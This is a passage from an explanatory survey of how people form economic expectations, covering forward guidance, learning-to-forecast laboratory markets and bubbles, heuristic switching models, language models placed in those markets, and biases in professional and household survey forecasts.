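Woodford and Yinxi Xie apply this to a financial crisis in which the interest rate is already at zero. With finite horizons, the slump is less severe than under rational expectations, because people do not foresee all its later stages. Transfers can reduce it further, and under certain conditions remove it, but they do less if the central bank raises interest rates as soon as they increase spending. The argument applies to novel policies, since households that had lived through several rounds of transfers and later taxes might learn to value the money less.

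### What did real announcements do?

Del Negro and colleagues compare three of the Federal Reserve's promises and find that their effects differed. After the August 2011 announcement, forecasters lowered their estimate of current growth by about 0.6 points, although the margin of error includes zero. After the September 2012 announcement, they raised their forecasts by about one point. The first statement also contained bad news about the economy, and people may have taken the promise as a sign that the Federal Reserve was pessimistic. The second was more hopeful and made clear that rates would stay low even after the recovery had strengthened, but it also announced new bond purchases. The estimate of 0.3 points comes from trying to separate these influences, and it is imprecise.

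Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) used an estimated model to estimate what would have happened if the Federal Reserve had made no promises and had followed its old rule as closely as it could. They found that guidance was counterproductive in the first years after the crisis. From late 2011, when the Federal Reserve began to name dates, guidance appears to have raised output and moved inflation closer to the target.

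Bundick and Smith (2020), as summarised by Eggertsson and Schüle, found that surprises about future interest rates during the Great Recession were small, and that a standard model predicts the response to small surprises well. This is evidence against a puzzle for ordinary announcements. It provides little evidence about long promises, where the theories in the table differ most, because central banks have hardly ever made them.

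Eggertsson and Schüle therefore turn to the 1930s for four larger policy changes. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off gold and promised to raise prices to their pre-Depression level. The appointment of a new head of the Federal Reserve in 1934 made the promise more credible. In 1937 the government appeared to abandon it, and in 1938 Roosevelt renewed it. Eggertsson and Schüle infer from long-term bond yields how long people expected rates to stay near zero. They find that, given those expectations, a standard model matches movements in output and inflation fairly well. However, the 1933 change also brought the New Deal, so interest-rate expectations may not explain all of its effects.

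Cieslak, McMahon and Pang (2024) conclude that the Federal Reserve's forceful guidance during the pandemic got across the message that rates would stay low, even though the new strategy behind it was hard to explain. A weak response to a promise therefore doesn't always mean that people failed to understand it.

A weak response can also have causes other than short horizons or limited reasoning. Del Negro and colleagues explain their finding with rational expectations. In their preferred model, people face a constant chance of dying and being replaced by newcomers, so the economy as a whole gives less weight to the distant future. People would also respond less if they doubted that the central bank would keep its word. All these theories can produce a small effect on output, but they imply different expectations, and recent work has started to use that difference. *Living Up to Expectations*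 (Cole, Martínez García and Sims, 2023, revised 2025) estimates a model of forward guidance directly from survey forecasts of inflation, growth and interest rates, and allows people to forecast in different ways and with less than full rationality.

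## How do people forecast in laboratory markets?

When output barely responds to a central bank's promise, economists can't easily tell whether people forecast badly, distrusted the bank or had some other reason not to spend. A "learning-to-forecast" experiment removes this difficulty because its participants only forecast. Each period they predict a price, and a computer calculates how much people with those forecasts would buy or sell and sets the price accordingly. Participants earn more the closer their forecasts are to the actual price. They know roughly how the market works, but only the experimenter knows its equation and can therefore calculate exactly what people with rational expectations would forecast.

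### Six people, fifty prices

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, put people into the crop-like and asset-like laboratory markets, which have feedback coefficients of −20/21 and 20/21 and the same equilibrium price of 60. There were six crop-like and seven asset-like markets, each with six people who forecast for 50 periods. Participants knew whether higher forecasts would raise or lower the price. They saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the other forecasts. For each period they received, in euros,

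**0.5 × (1 − (error/7)²), or nothing if the error was above 7**

A perfect forecast therefore earned 50 cents, an error of 1 earned 49, and an error of 5 earned 24. Participants earned about 22 euros on average for roughly 90 minutes.

In the crop-like markets, the price fluctuated for about five periods and then stayed close to 60, except for occasional disturbances when one participant made a mistake. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2010) report in *Evolutionary Selection of Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Markets* that the standard deviation of the price after those five periods was below 1 in four of the six markets. The noise in the equation alone would make it 0.5.

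None of the asset-like markets settled at 60. In four of them the price was still swinging slowly up and down in the last 30 periods. In the other three it became almost as steady as in the crop-like markets, but at the wrong level. The first price also mattered, as both markets that started more than 20 away from 60 had strong swings.

Rational expectations predict a price of 60, plus noise, from the first period in both kinds of market. Statistical learning does somewhat better. If people averaged past prices, the price in the asset-like market would also take an extremely long time to reach 60, but it would not swing.

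The swings came from people who followed trends. Heemeijer and colleagues found that 40 of the 78 participants used a simple rule based on the last price, their own last forecast, the equilibrium price and the last price change. In the asset-like markets, 15 of the 21 people with such a rule expected between 28 and 97 per cent of the last price change to be repeated. In the crop-like markets, only 3 of the 19 reacted to the last change, and two of those expected it to reverse.

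### When it pays to agree

Suppose five of the six participants in the asset-like market forecast 70, while the sixth works out that the equilibrium price is 60 and forecasts that. The sixth forecast lowers the price only to 67.9, so the five earn 46 cents each and the sixth participant earns nothing. The sixth would have earned the most by forecasting 69.4.

In the crop-like market, when five participants forecast 70, the sixth's best forecast is 53.2, and the price is then also 53.2. The five earn nothing, so they have to change their forecasts, and they can see that 70 was too high.

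The forecasts in the experiment show the same difference. In the 2006 version of their paper, Heemeijer and colleagues report that participants in the crop-like markets disagreed significantly more in periods 2 to 7 than those in the asset-like markets, although their prices converged much faster. Participants in the asset-like markets could not see one another's forecasts, yet they agreed almost at once on the wrong price. Because they all extrapolated from the same price, their errors did not cancel out as Muth's uncorrelated errors would.

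The strength of the feedback matters as well as its sign. *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games* (2008) concludes that the difference in feedback strength is essential to explaining why choices in repeated guessing games converge quickly when prices in these markets do not. If the coefficient were 2/3, as in one version of Nagel's game, six people who all forecast 70 would see a price of 66.7 and earn 39 cents each, instead of almost 50 with the markets' coefficient of 20/21. That coefficient equals 1/1.05 and follows from an interest rate of 5 per cent per period. If people traded every day, interest per period would be far lower and the coefficient even closer to 1.

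### Bubbles in a share market

Hommes and three co-authors had already run a harder version of the asset market, which Anufriev and Hommes (2012) describe in *Evolutionary Selection of Individual Expectations and Aggregate Outcomes in Asset Pricing Experiments*. Participants in groups of six advised pension funds on a share worth 60. They could calculate this value because they knew the average dividend and the interest rate, but they had to forecast the price two periods beyond the last one they had seen.

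In the first experiment, published in 2005, forecasts had to lie between 0 and 100. The price converged to 60 in only one of four markets and swung widely in the other three. Ten further markets included computer traders who always expected the true value and whose influence grew as the price moved away from that value. Swings were smaller in most of these markets but did not disappear. Under identical rules, the price rose smoothly towards 60 in some groups, kept swinging in others, and swung less and less in still others.

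One participant forecast exactly 60, the true value, for the first four periods. The others forecast lower prices, so the price came out well below 60, and the participant stopped forecasting the true value and began to follow trends.

The second experiment, published in 2008, removed the computer traders and allowed forecasts up to 1,000. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) counts a bubble whenever the price stays above 300 for at least three periods. By that measure, five of the six groups produced a bubble. The six groups' highest prices averaged about 790, thirteen times the true value.

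The bubbles that rational expectations allow grow much more slowly. At their growth rate of 5 per cent a period, a gap of 10 between the price and 60 would take 88 periods to reach 730. The laboratory bubbles took about 16 periods to reach their peak, and in four of the five the gap grew significantly faster than 5 per cent. The price then halved in about three periods.

### Switching between simple rules

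No single forecasting rule can explain why identical markets behave so differently. In 1997, William Brock and Hommes proposed that people choose among several rules and move towards those that have recently worked best. Anufriev and Hommes turned this idea into a "heuristic switching model" with four rules that resemble those participants actually used:

| Rule | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Adaptive | 65% of the last price + 35% of the rule's own last forecast |
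| Weak trend | last price + 0.4 × last price change |
| Strong trend | last price + 1.3 × last price change |
| Anchored | halfway between the last price and the average of all past prices, + last price change |

Each rule has a score, which falls with the square of its latest error:

**score = −(latest error)² + η × previous score**

The scores determine how much weight each rule has in the average forecast:

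**new weight = δ × old weight + (1 − δ) × exp(β × score) / (sum of exp(β × score) over all rules)**

Here η is how well people remember earlier errors, δ is the share of people who keep their rule without reconsidering it, and β is how strongly the rest respond to differences in the scores.

One step of a smaller model, which Anufriev and colleagues applied to the crop-like and asset-like markets, shows how this works. It has only an adaptive rule with a gain of 0.75 and a trend rule that expects the whole of the last price change to be repeated. β is 1.5, and δ and η are both 0.1. Suppose the last price was 50 and everyone forecasts 50 again. The price is then 50.5 in the asset-like market and 69.5 in the crop-like market. In the next period, half the weight is on each rule:

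| | Asset-like market | Crop-like market |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive forecast | 50.4 | 64.6 |
| Trend forecast | 51.0 | 89.0 |
| Price | 51.1 | 44.0 |
| New weight on the trend rule | 67% | 5% |

In the asset-like market, the trend rule is more accurate, so more people adopt it, which strengthens the trend. In the crop-like market, the trend rule misses by 45, and almost everyone abandons it for the adaptive rule, which moves the price towards 60. The same two rules with the same parameters therefore produce both patterns that Heemeijer and colleagues observed.

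Anufriev and Hommes tested the four-rule model on the share markets by predicting each price from the actual prices before it. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) in four of the 20 markets.

| Model | Smooth approach to 60 | Steady swings | Wide swings, no computer traders | Bubble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always expects 60 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 23.9 | 372 |
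| Naive forecasts | 0.2 | 1.6 | 16.1 | 126 |
| Adaptive forecasts | 0.2 | 2.1 | 18.9 | 168 |
| Strong trend rule | 0.8 | 0.9 | 13.5 | 54 |
| Four rules, fixed equal weights | 0.4 | 0.8 | 11.9 | 86 |
| Four rules with switching | 0.3 | 0.5 | 9.2 | 54 |

Comparing the last two rows isolates the effect of switching, which reduces the error in all four markets. But the strong trend rule alone does as well as the switching model in the bubble, and adaptive forecasts do slightly better where the price approaches 60 smoothly. Anufriev and Hommes also took the four rules from forecasts in some of the same markets, which gives their model an advantage. A tougher test is to fit β, η and δ to the earlier periods and then predict the last six or seven. On this test, the model was on average more accurate than a standard statistical forecast based on the last two prices. It did worse in simulations of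 all 50 periods from the start, where the swings had the wrong size and timing.

The first row is also a poor test of whether individuals were rational, because anyone who knew that the others were following a strong trend should have forecast a price much higher than 60. A fairer test is whether a person's forecasts were systematically wrong given what the others did. Saxena and colleagues find that this was true of 69 per cent of participants in the 2008 markets.

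### Language models in the same markets

Experiments with people are expensive, so economists have asked whether language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, could take the place of human participants. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, replaced the six participants in the crop-like and asset-like markets with six copies of either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Each copy received nearly the same instructions as people had and was required to explain its reasoning before giving a forecast.

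In the crop-like market, people usually reached a price of 60 within ten periods, while GPT-4 took 10 to 15 and GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the asset-like market, GPT-3.5 produced large, slow price swings, while GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, as one of the human groups did. Both models followed trends in the asset-like market but not in the crop-like one. Human participants expected 67 per cent of a price change in the asset-like market to be repeated, and GPT-4 came close to that figure.

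The resemblance had limits. The copies differed from one another much less than people do. GPT-4 always had access to every past price, but it failed to converge in either market if it could see only its latest explanation instead of the last three or more. When a GPT-3.5 bubble burst, the cause was apparently chance. One copy wrote that it expected the price to keep rising but gave a forecast 2.5 below its previous one, which was enough to stop the rise.

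Saxena and colleagues repeated the 2008 share market with 15 mostly newer models. Five of them produced bubbles, and three forecast 60 or very close to it throughout. The other seven produced neither bubbles nor rational forecasts. The table compares four of the models with people.

| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average highest price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
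| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 of 6 | 66 | – | – |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

Qwen3-14B, a fairly small model from Alibaba, matched people better than any rational-expectations solution did, though its bubbles grew faster and shrank more slowly. It produced bubbles only with its step-by-step reasoning switched on. This match is weak evidence that the model forecasts as people do, because with 15 models that behave so differently, one was likely to come close. The evidence would be stronger if the model also matched people in a market that nobody had used to select it.

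The three models that forecast 60 may have recognised the experiment. When asked, all three showed some knowledge of the original study or its result, and Gemini-3-Flash sometimes cited the price equation, which was not in its instructions. Qwen3-14B showed no such knowledge. But recognition can't be the whole explanation, because o3 also recognised the study and still produced bubbles.

When Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, it started by forecasting 60 but then began to follow the trend, like the human participant who gave up after four periods, and the bubbles became sharper. Its explanations included predictions of what the others would forecast. It earned an average of 536 points per period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies. A forecaster with rational expectations would have anticipated the others almost perfectly and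 earned close to the maximum of 1,300.

Only two of six models produced bubbles in markets made up of copies of themselves. When all six were in the same market, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, so economists could not have predicted the mixed market's behaviour from the single-model markets.

### Would more people, money or information help?

In a group of six, one person can move the price. In one of the 2005 markets, a participant who had been forecasting about 55 entered 5.25, probably a typing error, and the price suddenly fell. In a group of 100, an error of 50 in one forecast changes the price by only about half a unit, but large groups can still have bubbles. In *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments*, Bao, Hennequin and colleagues (2020) ran markets with 21 to 32 participants. Six of the seven markets had several large bubbles, which emerged even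 faster than in smaller groups. In *Bubbles, crashes and information contagion in large-group asset market experiments*, Hommes, Kopányi-Peuker and Sonnemans (2018) compared groups of six with groups of about 100 and found both stable markets and large bubbles at each size. When the price in these markets was far from its true value, some randomly chosen participants received news of this, which could break up a bubble.

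Higher pay would probably not help much either. If all six participants in the asset-like market forecast 70, each loses only about a quarter of a cent per period compared with a perfect forecast. Multiplying the pay by a hundred would raise that loss to about 23 cents, but it would also raise the loss from being the only one to forecast 60. Low stakes also cannot explain why people on the same pay scale found the equilibrium so quickly in the crop-like market.

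The lack of information is a more serious objection, because these participants never saw the model that their forecasts were supposed to match. But the participants in the crop-like market did not see it either, and they still reached 60. Participants in the share market had enough information to calculate the true value, but they had no assurance that the others would use it, and knowing the price equation would not have given them that assurance.

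Practice does not seem to prevent bubbles entirely either, since *Experience Does not Eliminate Bubbles* reports in its title that they persist among experienced participants. Professional investors might do better than the students Heemeijer and colleagues recruited, but they too have to forecast what other investors will pay.

Markets outside the laboratory also combine both kinds of feedback. Heemeijer and colleagues suggest that speculators, who buy when they expect higher prices, may explain why the prices of some storable commodities fluctuate so much, even though producers who expect higher prices supply more, which pushes prices down.

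## What do surveys of forecasts show?

Economists can use surveys of forecasts to test rational expectations. They cannot calculate the rational forecast for a real economy, as they can for a laboratory market, because nobody knows the economy's true equations. But the hypothesis implies that nothing people know when they make a forecast should help predict its error. If inflation forecasts were too low whenever oil prices had just risen, for example, forecasters could improve them by raising them after each oil price rise.

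Most of this work uses the American Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected predictions since 1968. About 40 anonymous experts take part each quarter. *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) reports that their average error is close to zero for most variables. But errors that average out over the years may still follow a pattern, as with the farmers who always expect 60.

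### Forecasts that move less than halfway

Older tests looked for variables that predicted the errors. Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, saw three weaknesses in this approach. An economist who tries enough variables will always find one that seems to work. The result does not reveal what the forecasters are doing wrong and, most importantly, it does not show whether their errors are large enough to matter for the economy. To avoid these problems, Coibion and Gorodnichenko used the latest change in the forecast itself:

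**actual value − average forecast = constant + b × (average forecast − previous average forecast) + surprise**

Both forecasts are for the same future date. If b is zero, the average forecast reflects news at once. If b is positive, forecasters as a group revise too little, and if it is negative, they revise too much.

For American inflation from 1969 to 2010, b was 1.23, or 1.2 in the version published in 2015. Suppose the average forecast of next winter's inflation rises from 2 to 2.5 per cent. With b = 1.2, inflation will on average be 3.1 per cent, 0.6 points above the new forecast. The forecasters should have raised their forecast by 1.1 points but raised it by only 0.5.

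To see what b measures, let G be the share of the news that the average forecast takes in each quarter:

average forecast = G × best forecast + (1 − G) × previous average forecast

Here the best forecast is one that uses all the available information. The revision is then G times the gap between the best forecast and the previous average, and the part of the gap that remains is 1 − G times as large as the original. Dividing the second by the first gives

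**b = (1 − G)/G**

With b = 1.2, G is about 0.45. At that rate, the average forecast reflects 70 per cent of the news after two quarters and 91 per cent after a year.

### How rational people can produce a slow average

Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed one explanation, called sticky information, in 2002. Keeping up with the economy takes effort, so each quarter only some people collect the latest information, and the rest keep their old forecasts. If G = 0.45 is the share who update each quarter, people update every six to seven months on average. This is plausible for households but not for professional forecasters. It would leave 55 per cent of their forecasts unchanged from one quarter to the next, but Bordalo and colleagues found that only about 5 per cent of individual forecasts of inflation in GDP prices were unchanged.

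Another explanation is that all forecasters update all the time but see the economy only roughly. Like the farmers who talk to local buyers, each forecaster has a clue with its own error and sensibly gives it only part of the weight, say 45 per cent. The errors cancel out across forecasters, so the average clue is accurate, but the average forecast still moves only 45 per cent of the way towards it. Nobody can correct this, because forecasters do not see one another's predictions when they make their own. In Christopher Sims's theory of rational inattention, the clues are imprecise even when the figures are public, because studying the figures closely takes time that people would rather spend on something else.

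Under both explanations, other variables should no longer help to predict the error once an economist knows the revision. Coibion and Gorodnichenko confirmed this for past inflation, interest rates and oil prices, but not for unemployment. They also found that forecasters took in news faster during recessions and after the attacks of September 2001, when the news was hard to miss.

Professional forecasters might also revise slowly to avoid looking inconsistent to their clients, which would produce the same equation. But Coibion and Gorodnichenko found similar results for consumers, who have no clients, so reputation is unlikely to be the main cause.

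### Individuals who react too much

If slow information is the only problem with forecasts, a person's revision to their own forecast should not predict their error, however poor their information. Bordalo and colleagues tested this on 22 sets of forecasts from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and Blue Chip, a survey of financial institutions. The average forecast reacted too little in 17 of the 22 sets, but individuals reacted too much in 14, and this overreaction was significant at the 5 per cent level in eight of those.

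The table gives b for some of the forecasts in the first survey, which look three quarters ahead.

| Variable | Average forecast | Individual forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation in GDP prices | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Growth of GDP in dollars | 0.56 | −0.22 |
| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month interest rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year interest rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |

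The figure of 0.18 is not significantly different from zero, so individual forecasts of the inflation measure that Coibion and Gorodnichenko studied are consistent with rationality. Individual forecasts of GDP growth are inconsistent with it, and individuals also react too little to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with diagnostic expectations. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people overrate outcomes that seem typical of what they have just seen. After good news, a boom becomes more likely than it was, and people treat it as likely even if it remains improbable. In the simplest case, where changes in the variable last, the forecast is

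**previous rational forecast + (1 + θ) × G × (signal − previous rational forecast)**

G is now the weight that a rational person would give to the signal, and θ measures how much forecasters exaggerate that weight. Estimates of θ average about 0.5, so forecasters react about 50% more strongly than they should.

Suppose everyone expected inflation of 2 per cent, but it has risen permanently to 4 per cent. If G is 0.4 and θ is 0.5, then (1 + θ) × G is 0.6. One forecaster receives a signal of 5 per cent. A rational forecaster with that signal would expect 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.2 per cent, but this one expects 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8 per cent. The forecasters' signals average 4 per cent, so their average forecast is 2 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.2 per cent, which is still too low. Individuals can therefore overreact while the average underreacts, as long as (1 + θ) × G is below 1.

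Mistakes in the data could also look like overreaction. If someone types 5 instead of 2.5, both the upward revision and the error that follows are false. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors for one future quarter with revisions for another, and the overreaction remained. Forecasters who want to stand out might also exaggerate on purpose, but anonymous forecasters overreacted too.

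The theory fits less well across variables. With θ at 0.5, it implies a b between −0.30 and −0.33 for individual forecasts of any variable whose movements persist, but the estimates range from −0.59 to 0.34. No positive θ can produce the underreaction for unemployment. Fuhrer studied individual answers from American and European professionals and from American consumers, and concluded that underreaction to new information was the most robust feature of those answers. The theory is also open to Moll's objection to models that start from the rational forecast.

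### Too little at first, too much later

A single coefficient may hide how forecast errors change over time. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, followed average forecasts for five years after two kinds of shock, one that accounts for most of the fluctuations in unemployment and one that accounts for most of those in inflation. The forecasts moved too little at first, but the errors changed sign after about four quarters for unemployment and six for inflation. From then on, forecasters expected the effects to be larger and longer-lasting than they were.

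Angeletos and colleagues explain this with noisy information and a tendency to think that changes last longer than they do. For example, suppose a shock raises unemployment by one point, and 80 per cent of the effect survives each quarter. Forecasters think that 90 per cent survives, and each quarter they correct their estimate of current unemployment by 45 per cent of its error. One quarter ahead, they then forecast as follows:

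| Quarters after the shock | Actual effect | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

In the early quarters, most forecasters have not yet noticed how much unemployment has risen. Later they know roughly how high it is but expect it to stay there. The regression on revisions gives most weight to the early quarters, when forecasts change most, so it shows underreaction. Individuals can overreact to their own information throughout, because they overestimate how long any change will last.

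This result counts against some theories of forward guidance. People who shrink their forecasts towards normal, as in Gabaix's model, or who reason through only a few rounds of other people's reactions should expect too small an effect throughout. Angeletos and colleagues therefore see little support for either theory. Their evidence is strong for ordinary recessions and bursts of inflation, which forecasters have seen before, but weaker for a new kind of central bank promise, where people have no past cases to extrapolate from and have to work out the consequences themselves.

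Adaptive expectations do not fully explain these data either. A rule that corrects part of each error can make the average forecast adjust slowly, but it does not explain why one forecaster's revisions help to predict another's errors. The revisions could help if each forecaster has information that the other lacks.

### The further ahead, the stronger the overreaction

*Overreaction and Forecast Horizon* (Halperin and Mazlish, 2025) examines average forecasts of growth, inflation, consumption and investment in 89 countries, with some forecasts dating back to 1989. Forecasts for up to a year ahead reacted too little to news, and those for two or more years ahead reacted too much. The overreaction was more than twice as strong in forecasts for six to ten years ahead as in forecasts for five years ahead. The pattern appeared in both rich and emerging economies.

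In the laboratory experiments in *Overreaction in Expectations* (Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), participants predicted series of numbers generated by fixed rules, so the experimenters knew the best forecast. These participants also overreacted to the latest number, and they overreacted more when they forecast further ahead or when changes in the series faded quickly. One interpretation is that a few high numbers lead people to raise their estimate of the long-run average, which affects distant forecasts most.

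Interest rate forecasts in the table above show a related pattern. Individuals underreact when they predict the three-month rate and overreact when they predict the ten-year rate, though both forecasts are for the same date. A ten-year rate depends largely on the short-term rates investors expect over the next decade, so anybody who predicts it is also judging the distant future.

The basic diagnostic formula cannot explain these differences, because it implies that people exaggerate news by the same proportion at every horizon. Bianchi, Ilut and Saijo (2025) modified it so that people overreact more at longer horizons and to weaker signals. In other theories, people trust their own information too much or overestimate how long changes last. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025) compares all three explanations in an experiment where participants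 forecast both the current and the next value of a variable. Having both forecasts helps to distinguish errors about the current value from errors about how long a change will last.

### Households, firms and the inflation they remember

Professional forecasters disagree far less than the public does. Mankiw, Reis and Justin Wolfers reported in 2003 that the middle half of professionals expected inflation of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 per cent for the coming year, while the middle half of American households ranged from 0 to 5 per cent. Firms can be as divided as households. A survey of managers in New Zealand found widespread disagreement about inflation that had already happened, according to the abstract reprinted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, although the central bank had been announcing inflation targets for almost 25 years. These people have different information, so they could not all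 reach the same forecast even if they all reasoned perfectly.

Part of the disagreement comes from age. Using 57 years of survey answers from American households, Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel showed in 2016 that people give extra weight to the inflation they have lived through. Their model resembles constant-gain learning, except that the gain falls with age. After the same surprise, a 30-year-old revises their forecast about twice as much as a 60-year-old, because the surprise makes up a larger part of the younger person's experience. This explains why young people expected much higher inflation than old people did in the late 1970s. Under rational expectations, a person's year of birth should make no difference, since anyone can look up the inflation of earlier decades.

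The inflation that followed the pandemic fits the pattern of slow reaction and later overshooting. In the University of Michigan's survey of American consumers, the typical household expected prices to rise by 3 per cent over the year from January 2021, but they rose by 7.5 per cent. In June 2022, when inflation peaked at 9.1 per cent, the typical household expected 5.3 per cent over the following year, but actual inflation was 3 per cent. Households' expectations for the next five to ten years hardly moved from about 3 per cent, which does not look like the strong long-run overreaction that Halperin and Mazlish found among professionals. A single episode cannot settle the matter, especially one with so many unusual causes.

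### Do survey answers guide decisions?

People seem to act on the beliefs they report in surveys, which suggests they don't just answer carelessly and think harder when their own money is at stake. Roth and Wohlfart (2020) showed Americans different professional forecasts of the risk of a recession. Those who saw a gloomier forecast became more pessimistic about the economy and their own prospects, and adjusted their spending plans and purchases of shares. Because the forecasts were assigned at random, the change in beliefs must have caused the change in plans. Malmendier and Nagel found that people's past experience of inflation helps to explain how much they borrow and what kind of mortgage they choose.

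Survey answers also improve models of whole economies. Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Kamdar report that the New Keynesian equation for inflation works better with surveyed expectations than with rational expectations.

But people may not act equally on all their forecasts. Halperin and Mazlish found that changes in short-term forecasts were most closely linked to later booms and slumps, even though long-term forecasts contained larger errors. This pattern would arise if people planned only a few years ahead and made little use of their long-term forecasts. However, earlier studies found the opposite for the United States, and a link between forecasts and booms does not prove that one causes the other.

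### Could rational people make these errors?

An economist looking back over forty years of data knows things that forecasters had to learn over time. Halperin and Mazlish cite work by Leland Farmer, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson on forecasts of American short-term interest rates. For most of the period from 1981 to 2019, forecasters expected rates to be higher than they turned out. This could happen if forecasters started with a mistaken idea of the normal rate and revised it sensibly as new data arrived.

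Suppose the interest rate has settled at 3 per cent, but forecasters think that 6 per cent is normal and that the rate moves a quarter of the way back to normal each year. They forecast 3.75 per cent, which is 0.75 points too high. If they give their initial belief as much weight as 20 years of data, their estimate of the normal rate falls to 5 per cent after ten years, when their forecast is 0.5 points too high, and to 4.5 per cent after twenty, when it is 0.375 points too high. Their forecasts stay too high for decades even though they use the evidence correctly.

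Eva and Winkler (2023), in *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, therefore propose the stricter test of whether someone could have predicted the errors from data available at the time. Most of the published regressions do poorly on this test. The bias in interest-rate forecasts is an important exception, and a mistaken starting belief could explain it. But Eva and Winkler studied forecasts for less than a year ahead. Halperin and Mazlish improved forecasts by predicting errors this way, and the gain was larger at longer horizons, so the case against rationality is stronger for distant forecasts than for near ones.

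The errors also change over time. When Angeletos and colleagues repeated Coibion and Gorodnichenko's regression for inflation, b was 1.53 for 1968 to 2017. When they started the sample in 1984, b was only 0.29 and not significantly different from zero. *Do Professional Forecasters Make the Same Systematic Forecast Errors Over Time?*, by Roman Frydman and a co-author, examines the same regression for 1970 to 2021 and concludes that forecasters do not make the same systematic errors over time.

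Frydman takes this as evidence that economists have misunderstood why the hypothesis fails. *Why the Rational Expectations Hypothesis Does Not Characterize Rational Expectations* attributes the failure to the assumption that anyone could have "complete probabilistic knowledge of the future", whereas most economists blame either poor information or irrational people. When the economy changes in a way that nobody could foresee, even well-informed, rational people will make errors that follow a pattern until the economy changes again, and then the pattern will change too.

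Unstable forecast errors are evidence against any theory in which people have one fixed bias, such as a constant θ. But they are consistent with explanations other than Frydman's. Slow-information theories predict that people pay more attention when inflation is volatile, as it was before 1984, and the learners in the interest-rate example make errors that shrink as they learn.

Frydman's alternative also has drawbacks. Frydman and Goldberg build models in which change is moderate for long stretches, during which inflation might, for instance, rise and fall with the interest rate. The models don't specify when a stretch begins or ends. This reflects the limits of what people can know, but it makes the models hard to refute, because an economist can attribute a failed prediction to the end of a stretch. The models would also be hard to use for comparing two policies in advance, which was Lucas's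 main reason for wanting a theory of expectations.
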